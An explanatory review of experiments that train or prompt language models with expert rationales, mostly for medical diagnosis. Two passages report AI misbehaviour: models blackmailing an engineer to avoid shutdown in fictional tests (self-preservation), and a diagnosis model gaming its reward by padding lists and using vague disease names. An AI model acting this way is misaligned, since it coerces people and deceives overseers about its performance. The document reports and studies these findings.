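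Deleting the name of the diagnosis from the text removes only the obvious leak. If rationales written backward from the diagnosis always mention independence for mild cognitive impairment and never do for Alzheimer's disease, the choice of findings reveals the diagnosis as reliably as its name would. An expert who reasons forward from the findings should also produce a rationale that predicts the diagnosis. The difference is whether the writer considered the contrary findings, which the finished paragraph may not show.

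A training objective can be based on a model's behaviour instead of an expert's wording. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the DPO formula to train a model to explain a reward model's scores, but each training pair contains two sets of proposed mechanisms instead of two answers. Counterfactual tests on the reward model determine which set is preferred. In the teacher's case, one might delete the search for treatable causes from answer B and see whether the score falls. An explanation that attributes the score to the search would then be preferred only if the score depends on it, no matter how much a neurologist liked the explanation. The explainer is separate from the model it explains, so this method doesn't by itself make a diagnosing model's own rationales faithful.

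## Experiments that put diagnostic rationales in prompts and training data

A model may diagnose more accurately after training on rationales even if nothing in the training forces it to use them. Kwon and colleagues tested for this gain in an early clinical experiment, presented at AAAI in 2024. Their strongest model, GPT-4, is long out of date, but later studies have kept much of the design.

### Rationales for Alzheimer's patients

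The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative supplied 7,124 records, and an Australian study of ageing supplied 428 more for testing only. The three diagnoses were about equally common in both test sets, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Kwon and colleagues turned each MRI scan into text so that GPT-4 could process it. They measured the size of 14 brain regions and compared each one with the averages for demographically similar people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. If a region was smaller than the midpoint between the averages for mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, they recorded severe atrophy there.

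GPT-4 then wrote twenty candidate rationales, and radiologists chose two as worked examples for the prompt. These are the results on 759 test records, as percentages diagnosed correctly:

| GPT-4's prompt | All | Alzheimer's disease | Mild cognitive impairment | Normal cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.6 | 99.6 | 24.3 | 42.1 |
| Five examples with diagnoses only | 62.6 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 40.1 |
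| Two examples with rationales | 68.4 | 76.2 | 40.5 | 89.3 |

Prompts containing two examples with rationales scored almost six points higher than prompts containing five examples without them, though the gap was under three points on the Australian records. But all of the improvement came from people with normal cognition. GPT-4 missed more of the patients who had either disease, and the share of patients with mild cognitive impairment it diagnosed correctly fell from 57.5% to 40.5%.

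Kwon and colleagues conclude that rationales can keep a model from favouring one diagnosis. The results in the table fit that conclusion when compared with prompts that had no examples, where GPT-4 correctly identified nearly everyone with Alzheimer's disease but misclassified most healthy people. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the rationales made GPT-4 more likely to call people healthy.

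One of the two worked examples was supposed to teach GPT-4 how to reach a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, but its rationale partly contradicts that diagnosis. The patient scores 26 out of 30, has severe atrophy in many regions, doesn't carry APOE4, and has a recorded diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The rationale, which GPT-4 wrote, treats the absence of APOE4 as a sign that the decline is "likely not due to this form of dementia", and ends with a diagnosis of a "major neurocognitive disorder" without saying which.

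In the second half of the experiment, GPT-4 wrote backward rationales for the training records, prompted to pretend it did not know the diagnosis. Three smaller language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, then learned to write the rationale followed by the diagnosis. This method is called distillation, with GPT-4 as the teacher and the smaller models as the students.

The students scored 66.5%, 68.4% and 71.5% on the main test set, against GPT-4's 68.4%. On the Australian records they scored between 66% and 70%, against GPT-4's 62.6%. But the students had trained on about 6,000 labelled records and GPT-4 was given only two, so it is more informative to compare them with students trained on the diagnoses alone. Kwon and colleagues report a significant improvement over those students, though they show its size only in a chart. They also combined a language model with a network that processes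 the scans directly. When trained with rationales on a quarter of the data, this combination outperformed versions trained on all of the data without rationales.

### What the radiologists thought

Two radiologists rated 240 rationales on a scale of 0 to 5 for consistency with the record, medical correctness, specificity, helpfulness in reaching the right diagnosis, and resemblance to human reasoning. Half of the rationales were for patients whom all five models had misdiagnosed. The average ratings were above 4 on almost every criterion, and the lowest was 3.45.

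For comparison, the radiologists also rated rationales that GPT-4 wrote after being given the correct diagnosis. Providing the diagnosis made little difference to the ratings for patients the models had diagnosed correctly, but lowered them on every criterion for misdiagnosed patients. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the original doctors had evidence missing from the written records, so GPT-4 had to justify diagnoses that the records didn't support. This is a problem for the training data too, because the student models learned from rationales written this way for every training record, with no filter to remove those that argued for unsupported diagnoses.

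Kwon and colleagues describe GPT-4's unprompted rationales as faithfully reflecting the clinical evidence, meaning that the rationales agree with the record. This agreement does not make them faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

The radiologists also examined 32 rationales from cases that GPT-4 misdiagnosed. Twenty-four (75%) were medically correct, though a few of these had wording problems, such as calling a reassuring finding a "positive sign", which in radiology usually means an abnormal one. The other eight contained a medical error.

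Most of the wrong diagnoses came with a rationale that contained no false statement, so checking the facts in the rationales would have caught only a quarter of these errors. Kwon and colleagues lean towards the explanation that GPT-4 didn't base the diagnosis on the rationale, and suggest generating the two in separate stages. But a list of true findings can also lead to the wrong diagnosis if it omits or underweights the decisive one, and in some cases the decisive finding may not have been in the record. The sample is too small, and the analysis too simple, to distinguish between these explanations.

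### Reasons from published case reports

Other early work prompted models to reason as clinicians do. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Reasoning Prompts Reveal the Potential for Large Language Model Interpretability in Medicine*, had clinicians check the reasoning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for logical inconsistencies. Manual review limits such studies to small samples. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, found a much larger supply of clinicians' reasoning in case reports, articles in which doctors describe unusual patients and explain how they reached the diagnosis.

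The researchers began with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", since a differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into the patient's presentation, a numbered list of its authors' reasons for the diagnosis with supporting quotations, and the final diagnosis. It also scored the reports for thoroughness and for whether they discussed real alternatives. A Google model then checked the results against the original articles. This left 14,489 cases, with 897 in the test set and 13,092 in the training set.

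Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and found no invented details in 98% of them. They judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. In 8% of cases, the diagnosis wasn't faithful to the article or couldn't reasonably be inferred from the presentation.

These reasons are closer to expert reasoning than GPT-4's rationales are, but the doctors wrote them after they knew the diagnosis. In that sense, they are also backward rationales.

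To compare a model's reasoning with the doctors', Wu and colleagues defined reasoning recall. If case report $i$ gives $m_i$ reasons and the model's chain of thought contains $k_i$ of them, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{reasoning recall} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{m_1} + \frac{k_2}{m_2} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{m_N}\right)$$

One report concerns a patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder that makes copper build up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a recurrence of Wilson disease, a side effect of the drug tacrolimus, and other medical or drug-related causes. Before fine-tuning on the case reports, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of these three reasons and attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After fine-tuning, it gave all three and diagnosed schizophrenia.

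An automated judge decides whether a reason appears in the chain of thought, and a physician agreed with 84 of 89 of its decisions. But this measure of recall doesn't penalise false or irrelevant reasons, so a model can raise its score by writing more, and models with longer reasoning did score higher (a correlation of 0.79). Wu and colleagues also sampled ten answers per case and measured recall on a correct answer if there was one. This favours models that are often right, and may account for part of the 0.71 correlation they found between recall and accuracy.

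In May 2025, DeepSeek R1 had the best recall, at 64%. Its first answer was correct in 32% of cases, and at least one of its ten answers was correct in 48%. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate, at 47% and 64.5%, but Wu and colleagues couldn't measure its recall because OpenAI didn't release its full reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

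The fine-tuning results are more useful here. Wu and colleagues had each model rewrite the numbered reasons as continuous text for its own training, so that the text would not include knowledge from a stronger model. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning. The last column covers 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which were not in the training data.

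| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct on first answer | Correct within ten answers | NEJM, within ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 → 52.2 | 24.8 → 30.3 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 29.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 48.5 | 16.1 → 27.8 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 21.2 → 30.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4 → 48.6 | 17.4 → 24.9 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 12.3 → 25.2 |

(The abstract reports average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall. Going by the table, these are the wrong way round.)

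The gains are large and carry over to another source of cases. But the comparison is with the same models before any training on case reports, so it doesn't separate the effect of the doctors' reasons from the effect of seeing 13,092 cases with their diagnoses. The table also gives some cause to doubt that the models improved mainly by learning to reason as the doctors did. If they had, accuracy and recall would probably have risen together, but Llama's accuracy within ten answers rose the most, by almost 15 points, while its recall rose by only 3. Three models are too few to settle the question.

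MedReason-8B is a version of the same Llama model that had already been trained on machine-written reasoning guided by a knowledge graph. Before the new fine-tuning, it was more accurate than Llama but recalled fewer of the doctors' reasons, so training on rationales can also improve a model's diagnoses while making its reasoning less like the experts'.

### When experts' own words teach badly

Experts usually write for other experts and leave out what their readers already know. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in mobile network standards while working on *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* Engineers who want to correct a standard file a change request that states the reason for the change, a summary of it, and the consequences of not making it. Dong and colleagues collected about 190,000 approved requests and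 trained models to find and explain weaknesses in the standards.

Training on the engineers' text as it stood made the models worse. Many of the reasons were as brief as saying that a certain element "requires correction", and Dong and colleagues think that such examples teach a model to memorise answers. They therefore had larger models expand each request into a fuller explanation, working backward from the engineers' answer. After this and two other stages of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found the weakness in about 58 of 200 security-related test cases within five attempts, up from 18. GPT-4o found 29. (OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, found 128 with no special training.)

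The expansion may also introduce errors, though. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the engineers summarised the change by writing that the element "is defined in" a container called anyExt. The expanded version criticises the element's position inside anyExt and recommends moving it out. It seems to present the correction as the fault. If so, the model learned from a fluent explanation that supports the opposite of what the engineers had decided.

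The larger models may also have added knowledge of their own. Stronger models generally produced more useful expansions, which Dong and colleagues attribute to better distillation. Their results therefore show that terse expert text is poor training material on its own, but not that fuller wording alone explains the improvement.

Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, compared human-written and machine-written rationales in prompts. The task was to decide whether a skill is essential for an activity, such as verbal communication for mentoring. Four annotators at Amazon labelled 973 such pairs, and all four agreed on only 22%. They then discussed the disputed pairs, settled on answers, and wrote 314 rationales. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance false alarms against misses.

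| Model | Instructions only | With ten human rationales | With ten model-written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Human rationales helped the weaker models but made the strongest one considerably worse. Itoku and colleagues conclude that model-written rationales are better than human ones for teaching models. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten examples with rationales of either kind were worse than none. Model-written rationales helped it only when there were more examples. It scored 0.95 with 300 examples, and 0.97 with 200 examples and extended thinking.

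The comparison favoured the model-written rationales, because an optimiser generated six candidates for each and kept those that worked best on validation data, while the human rationales were used as written. The two kinds also differ in content. The human rationale for mentoring is a single sentence about the need to articulate expectations and give feedback. The model's is a long list covering whether mentoring could succeed without speech and what would go wrong. That is the right test for whether speech is essential, whereas the annotators' sentence mostly explains why it is useful. An expert who knew what the rationale was for might have written a better one.

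The best model's judgments differed from the agreed labels on 16 pairs, and after reading its rationales, the annotators sided with the model on all 16. Itoku and colleagues take this to mean that the original labels were human errors. They may have been, but the annotators read only the model's rationales before deciding, so the result could also reflect how persuasive those rationales were.

In mathematics, leaving out the explanations can work even better. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave seven models prompts with eight worked examples. The first version showed only correct solutions. The second showed a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and the correct solution, and the third left out the explanation. The third version beat the second in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. Its average advantage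 in solving new problems was 1.9 percentage points.

The models seem to have worked out the explanations for themselves. Human raters scored how well the models explained what was wrong with a new solution. The average score out of 2 was 0.98 with the prompt without explanations, 1.01 with the prompt that included them, and 0.68 with the prompt that showed only correct solutions.

GPT-4 wrote the explanations in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't test expert reasons. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because both solutions show their steps and anyone who compares them can see the mistake. It is harder to tell why the neurologist preferred answer B to answer A, because the two differ in many ways.

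### Rationales after the answer, and out of order

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, took the rationales themselves apart. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote short rationales for commonsense questions, given the correct answers, and three smaller students trained on them. In some versions the rationale came before the answer, as it did for Kwon and colleagues' students, and in others it came after. Some versions also scrambled the order of its tokens. These are the students' scores on one of the three question sets:

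| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

The students did best when the rationale came after the answer. At test time, such a student answers before writing its rationale, so the rationale can't influence the answer. The benefit must come from how training on the rationale changed the model's weights. Just and colleagues' method relies on the same indirect effect, which evidently works here.

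A rationale doesn't have to be a coherent argument to help. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a scrambled rationale placed after the answer worked nearly as well as the original, and so did the 15 tokens with the most influence on the answer, as measured by gradients. But the tokens have to carry relevant information. The benefit almost vanished when the researchers replaced the rationale with words similar in meaning to the answer. Meaningless filler tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat, but never as much as a rationale. The useful part seems to be the words that connect the question to the answer, such as "strength" and "throw" for a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster.

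People were worse than the gradient calculation at finding these tokens. On another set of questions, GPT-2 scored 59.1% with answers only, 71.3% with the tokens the calculation picked, and 67.1% with words that crowd workers had marked as necessary. The workers' choices overlapped heavily with the calculation's but missed about 40% of its tokens. The reason a person sees for an answer apparently differs somewhat from what a small model needs to learn it.

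When scrambled text came before the answer, the students probably scored poorly in part because they rely on the rationale in this order. But the scores are too low for that to be the only cause. One student got only 20.5% right on a set of two-option questions, where guessing would get about 50%. It must often have failed to produce a usable answer, perhaps because the scrambled text it had generated kept it from reaching one.

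The result limits what one can infer from the clinical experiments. A student model that becomes more accurate after training on rationales may have learned which findings go with which diagnoses, and may not need the rationale to make a diagnosis. Kwon and colleagues' students and the models fine-tuned on case reports could both have improved in this way. But the result comes from small models answering simple questions, with rationales of about 36 tokens. In a long calculation, each step depends on the one before, and no model can skip to the end. A diagnosis that requires ruling out five alternatives probably falls between those simple questions and a long calculation.

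### Rationales as temporary hints

All the training experiments so far have the model imitate the text of a rationale. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, October 2026) uses the text only to help the model find a good answer of its own. The method is motivated by a weakness of GRPO. If every sampled answer to a hard question is wrong, all the answers get the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing.

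Their method, RGPO, cuts the reference rationale for each question into equal pieces and starts by showing the model none of them. If all of the model's answers are wrong, RGPO shows it one more piece in the next round of training. If any answer is right, RGPO shows it one fewer. For the retired teacher, the first piece might include only the fact that 25 is a low score for someone with sixteen years of schooling. RGPO would show the model the point about her independence only if it kept failing.

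In each round the model answers both with and without the hint. An answer written with the hint becomes training material only if it scores higher than every answer written without it, and the model then learns to produce it from the original question alone. If an unaided answer is right with probability $p$ and a hinted one with probability $s$, then $K$ unaided and $K_g$ hinted attempts produce at least one right answer with probability

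$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

With four attempts of each kind, $p$ = 1% and $s$ = 30%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 77%, compared with 8% for eight unaided attempts.

Phan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On three tests of other subjects, it averaged 32.2%, compared with 28.3% for GRPO.

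They also ran a simulation with flawed rationales, which is relevant because experts make mistakes. The reference rationales were wrong about three of the eight difficult kinds of decision. A model that imitated them got 12.8% of the hard test problems right. A model that always saw the full rationale during training learned to copy the answer from it, and fell to about 1% when the rationale was removed. Plain GRPO never solved a hard problem. RGPO reached 99.5%, although it accepted only about seven hinted answers per run on average. Without the rule that a hinted answer must beat the unaided ones, RGPO did about as badly as imitation.

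The method must check answers automatically, and a recorded diagnosis could serve as the check. It would then accept a poor argument that leads to the right diagnosis, as STaR does.

### Reasons for good conduct

In a different field, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared training on reasons with training on examples. Its earlier research had shown that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to train this behavior out of older Claude models.

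*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary on the website Clauday, gives the main figures. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, training on examples of good responses reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. In another dataset, the model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas instead of facing temptations itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test.

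Training directly on cases similar to the test had another drawback. Kutasov and colleagues found that it improved the score on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. As with bare verdicts, the model learned what to do in one kind of situation without learning what the situations had in common.

This comparison has an advantage over the clinical ones because it measures what the model does, not whether a specialist likes its explanation. It is still unclear how the deliberation helps. The model might deliberate during the test and act on its conclusions, or training on the deliberation might have changed its tendencies directly, as the scrambled rationales did for the small student models. Ethical advice is also very different from neurology, where a good reason depends on particular facts about the disease.

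In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples can end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. Similarly, the neurologist's choice of B over A could teach one model to look for treatable causes and another to be brief, depending on how each model's earlier documents explained neurologists' preferences.

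## Experiments that supply domain knowledge as rules, graphs and retrieved text

In most of the experiments so far, the medical knowledge in a rationale came from whoever wrote it, whether a doctor or GPT-4. Other researchers supply the knowledge separately, so the rationale can cite something a reader can look up. For the retired teacher, they might give the model a rule about which questions to ask first, a guideline's criteria for dementia, or a reference article on memory scores and schooling.

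### Urology rules as preference pairs

In *RuleAlign*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that questions patients in the order a urologist would. They drew up rules for 32 urological diseases from diagnostic guidelines, and urologists reviewed every rule. Under each rule, the doctor asks about symptoms, then examination results, then medical history, before giving a diagnosis. Each rule also lists the symptoms, tests and history that matter most for the disease.

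GPT-4 turned existing pairs of questions and diagnoses into doctor-patient conversations, then rewrote them to follow the rules. Specialists checked 100 of the conversations and approved nearly 70, so perhaps a third of the 2,267 used for training did not meet their standard.

In each preference pair, the preferred answer is the doctor's reply from a rewritten conversation. Wang and colleagues first used a fine-tuned model's reply at the same point in the conversation as the rejected answer, but after DPO on these pairs, two of their three models performed worse than with fine-tuning alone. They then sampled several replies and rejected the one that least resembled the preferred answer. They also constructed bad replies by repeating something the doctor had already said or by moving a later question forward. The pairs contain no reasons, so the model has to infer the rule from the preferences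 alone.

In one published conversation, a simulated patient reports a dull pain on the right side of the waist. The trained model asks about the pain, then about urine tests and ultrasound. The patient says an ultrasound showed a strong echo, 15 by 12 millimetres, in the right ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder) and a kidney swollen with urine. The model suggests a stone as the cause and asks about a CT scan, then about past illnesses. The patient mentions diabetes, and the model concludes that a stone in the ureter probably caused the swelling. In a training pair for such a conversation, the question about the pain might be the preferred opening reply and the question about diabetes the rejected one.

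The conversation follows the rule, but the final questions, about past illnesses, seem to have added nothing to the diagnosis. The model had already suggested the stone as soon as it received the ultrasound, but its conclusion cites the diabetes as part of the basis for the diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 44 simulated patients:

| Score | Fine-tuned | Plain DPO | RuleAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
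| Completeness of the information gathered | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Choice of tests to ask about | 26.4 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| Logic of the diagnosis | 20.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Logic of the treatment | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

RuleAlign gathered somewhat more information than plain DPO, but its diagnoses were no better (a score of 31.8 would be 14 patients out of 44). In a separate test of single replies, RuleAlign raised word overlap with the reference conversations by about half a point over fine-tuning for two models and by 11 points for the third. The third model had been writing replies about five times too long, and plain DPO also fixed most of the excess length.

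These comparisons don't measure what the rules add, because all three versions in the table were trained on the rule-based conversations. They differ only in whether DPO followed and which rejected replies it used. The natural comparison would be with a model trained on the conversations as they were before GPT-4 applied the rules, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

### Guideline criteria as a graph

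In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) made the links between findings and diagnoses explicit. For each of 25 disease categories, they used published guidelines to draw a graph that runs from a first suspicion to a final diagnosis and lists the criteria that support each step. Nine physicians then went through 511 hospital notes. For each criterion on the path to the patient's diagnosis, they marked the passage that met it and explained why the passage supported that step. They also removed any text that revealed the diagnosis.

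A model has to produce the same three things: the observations, the reasons they matter, and the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues score them separately. The diagnosis is right or wrong. If $O$ is the set of observations the doctors marked, $\hat{O}$ the model's set, and $m$ the number of shared observations that the model links to the same diagnostic step for a matching reason, then

$$\text{observation score} = \frac{|O \cap \hat{O}|}{|O \cup \hat{O}|}, \qquad \text{explanation score} = \frac{m}{|O \cap \hat{O}|}$$

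Suppose the doctors mark eight observations, the model marks ten, and six are the same. Six of the twelve different observations are shared, so the observation score is 0.5. If the model uses three of those six as the doctors did, the explanation score is also 0.5.

One of the notes describes a patient with a haemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding. It mentions a temporary loss of vision and a pool of blood in the thalamus, deep in the brain. According to the doctors, the loss of vision supports only the suspicion of a stroke, and the blood identifies the type. GPT-4 found both observations but took the loss of vision as proof of an ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked vessel. It treated the blood as a minor clue and got the diagnosis wrong. GPT-4 gets credit for both findings in the observation score, and the explanation score shows where it went wrong.

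GPT-4's average scores depended on how much of the graph it received:

| Knowledge in the prompt | Diagnosis | Observations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Diagnostic steps | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Diagnostic steps and their criteria | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The prompts for the first row also differed in other ways. Adding the criteria made GPT-4's explanations much more like the doctors' but didn't make its diagnoses more accurate. Part of that gain arises because the doctors had the same criteria available when they wrote their explanations. The larger of two Llama 3 models gained almost five points in diagnosis, while the smaller one and GPT-3.5 lost a few.

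Wang and colleagues' explanation score measures agreement with doctors. They call this faithfulness, but it is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A model that relied on a referral letter could still score well by filling in the guideline's criteria in its explanation.

A smaller experiment in the same work used 73 notes that lacked a finding needed for the diagnosis. The physicians had added a plausible finding to each. With the full graph, GPT-4 diagnosed 26% of these patients correctly from the original notes and 59% from the amended ones. The added findings clearly influenced many of the diagnoses, regardless of the explanations given.

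### Looking things up in radiology

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for text relevant to a question and puts it in the prompt. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions, using articles from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site. The questions described the scans in words.

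One multiple-choice question concerns a patient with general symptoms and a mass in the left atrium, by the wall between the two atria. The options are three kinds of tumour and a blood clot. The system searches for each option separately and refines the search if necessary. It then compiles a report with cited evidence for and against each option and a neutral conclusion. The model reads this report before choosing an answer.

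Four of the models had already been fine-tuned for medicine. As a group, they scored 67% both without retrieval and with a conventional single search, and 75% with the multi-step search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these models and for general models of the same size and family.

| Model family and size | General | General with multi-step search | Medical | Medical with multi-step search |
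|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 46 | 62 | 56 | 66 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 65 | 76 | 71 | 81 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 76 | 83 | 72 | 79 |

In three of the four rows, the general model with retrieval beat the medical model without it, though the Llama rows compare slightly different versions and a gap of five points is about five questions. Fine-tuning and retrieval seem to supply partly different knowledge, since retrieval helped the medical models about as much as the general ones. But on a second set of 65 exam questions, the medical models' gain was not statistically significant. The largest models gained little even on the first set, and today's stronger models would probably gain less.

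GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports given to the models, so some of the improvement in the smallest models may come from its summaries of the evidence rather than from the reference text. One radiologist's score also rose from 51% to 68% with the reports.

The same radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions, under a standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions, but only from about 66% to 69% on the other 56, as calculated from the overall figures. This is good evidence that relevant text improved the answers. However, about half of all the correct answers came with text that did not meet the radiologist's standard. The models probably produced those answers mostly from what they had learned in training, and a reader could not have told this from seeing a correct answer beside its references.

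### Retrieved cases of epilepsy

Retrieval can also supply solved cases. Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy need to know where in the brain the seizures start, and how a seizure looks or feels gives some indication of this. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had models choose among seven brain regions from short descriptions of seizures. The correct answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgery.

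Without retrieval, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral were about equally good at this, and comparable to two clinicians, but GPT-4 explained its answers better. A clinician rated 57% of GPT-4's explanations as correct, compared with 30% of Mixtral's. The researchers also looked up the publications that the models cited, and found that 76% of GPT-4's citations were accurate, compared with 19% of Mixtral's. For a flinging movement of the right arm, both models chose the correct region, but Mixtral placed it on the wrong side of the brain and cited incorrect evidence.

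Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, added retrieval to the same task. For each description, they found the three most similar ones by word overlap and put them in the prompt with their correct regions. They also shuffled the order of the regions and took the median of five answers. Compared with taking the median alone, the F1 score (out of 100, weighted by how common each region is) rose from 39.6 to 54.4 for one version of Mistral and by less for five other models, but fell for the seventh. Plain accuracy rose significantly only for Mistral and fell by 18 and 9 points for the two models with biomedical training.

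A simple program that combined the labels of the most similar descriptions, without using a language model, scored 55.7, higher than any of the seven models with retrieval. Many descriptions occur more than once in the dataset, so a search could return the exact phrase in question along with its answer. When Yuan and colleagues kept identical descriptions apart, the program's score fell to 50.4, and when they also separated cases from the same publication, it fell to 49.0. They didn't repeat the language-model tests under these conditions, so some of the models' gains may also come from copying.

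Yuan and colleagues report a "retrieval faithfulness" score, which measures how closely a model's answer agrees with the labels of the retrieved cases. They note that a model can raise its score by copying a wrong label. They also measure separately how often a model cites a source and how often the cited source is in the dataset's bibliography. One biomedical model cited sources in only 13% of its answers, but 93% of its citations were in the bibliography. Another model always cited a source, and 43% of its sources were in the bibliography.

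### Rewarding a model for asking for tests

In these experiments, the researchers or a search program chose the evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to request its own evidence. The model reads a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, and requests tests that would distinguish between them. It then receives test results and gives a final diagnosis.

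They trained the model with GRPO. An answer in the right format earns

$$R = R_d + R_e - 0.3 \times [\text{cheating}]$$

The term $R_e$ is a bonus of 0.1 if a larger model judges that the requested tests would separate the listed diagnoses. If the correct diagnosis is in position $i$ on a list of $n$, then

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{e^{-1/\tau} + e^{-2/\tau} + \dots + e^{-n/\tau}}$$

and $R_d$ is zero if the correct diagnosis is missing. Suppose the model puts mild cognitive impairment first on a list of three for the retired teacher. With $\tau$ at 0.8, this earns 0.73, and padding the list to ten lowers the reward only to 0.71. With $\tau$ at 1.5, the same padding lowers it from 0.56 to 0.49. Hua and colleagues therefore use 0.8 before the test results are in, when a long list does little harm, and 1.5 afterwards.

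The cheating penalty was introduced because models added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and they used names so vague that the judge accepted them for many diseases.

Hua and colleagues compared several versions of the diagnosis reward:

| Diagnosis reward | Correct diagnosis on the first list (%) | Final diagnosis correct (%) | Average length of the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
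| 1 if the list contains it, otherwise 0 | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.6 |
| $\tau$ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| $\tau$ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.3 |
| $\tau$ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.4 |

Changing $\tau$ between the stages raised the accuracy of the final diagnosis by about six points over the best fixed value. A model of the same size trained to imitate another model's reasoning got 30.1% of final diagnoses right, and the best 32-billion-parameter models got just under half right.

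The table doesn't show whether rewarding requests for evidence helps, because every row includes the bonus for good tests. Hua and colleagues mention a trial run without the test judge but report only that it took 28 hours instead of 40. The bonus is also small next to the diagnosis reward of up to 1, and it depends on how the judge rates the request, not on whether the results helped the model. The simulator that supplies missing test results is given the correct diagnosis and generates results to fit it, so they may be tidier than a real laboratory's.

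### A source can support a claim without having produced it

When a rationale cites a guideline or an article, a reader can check whether the source exists and supports the claim. This check catches invented facts even if the rationale doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Some medical researchers call this kind of support faithfulness. The "evidence faithfulness" scale in *MedCEG* (2025), for example, gives full marks when a reader can trace every step to the case description.

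Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish such support from faithfulness. They call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. For example, a model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model generated the answer from its training and the answer was then matched to a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the printed text is the same.

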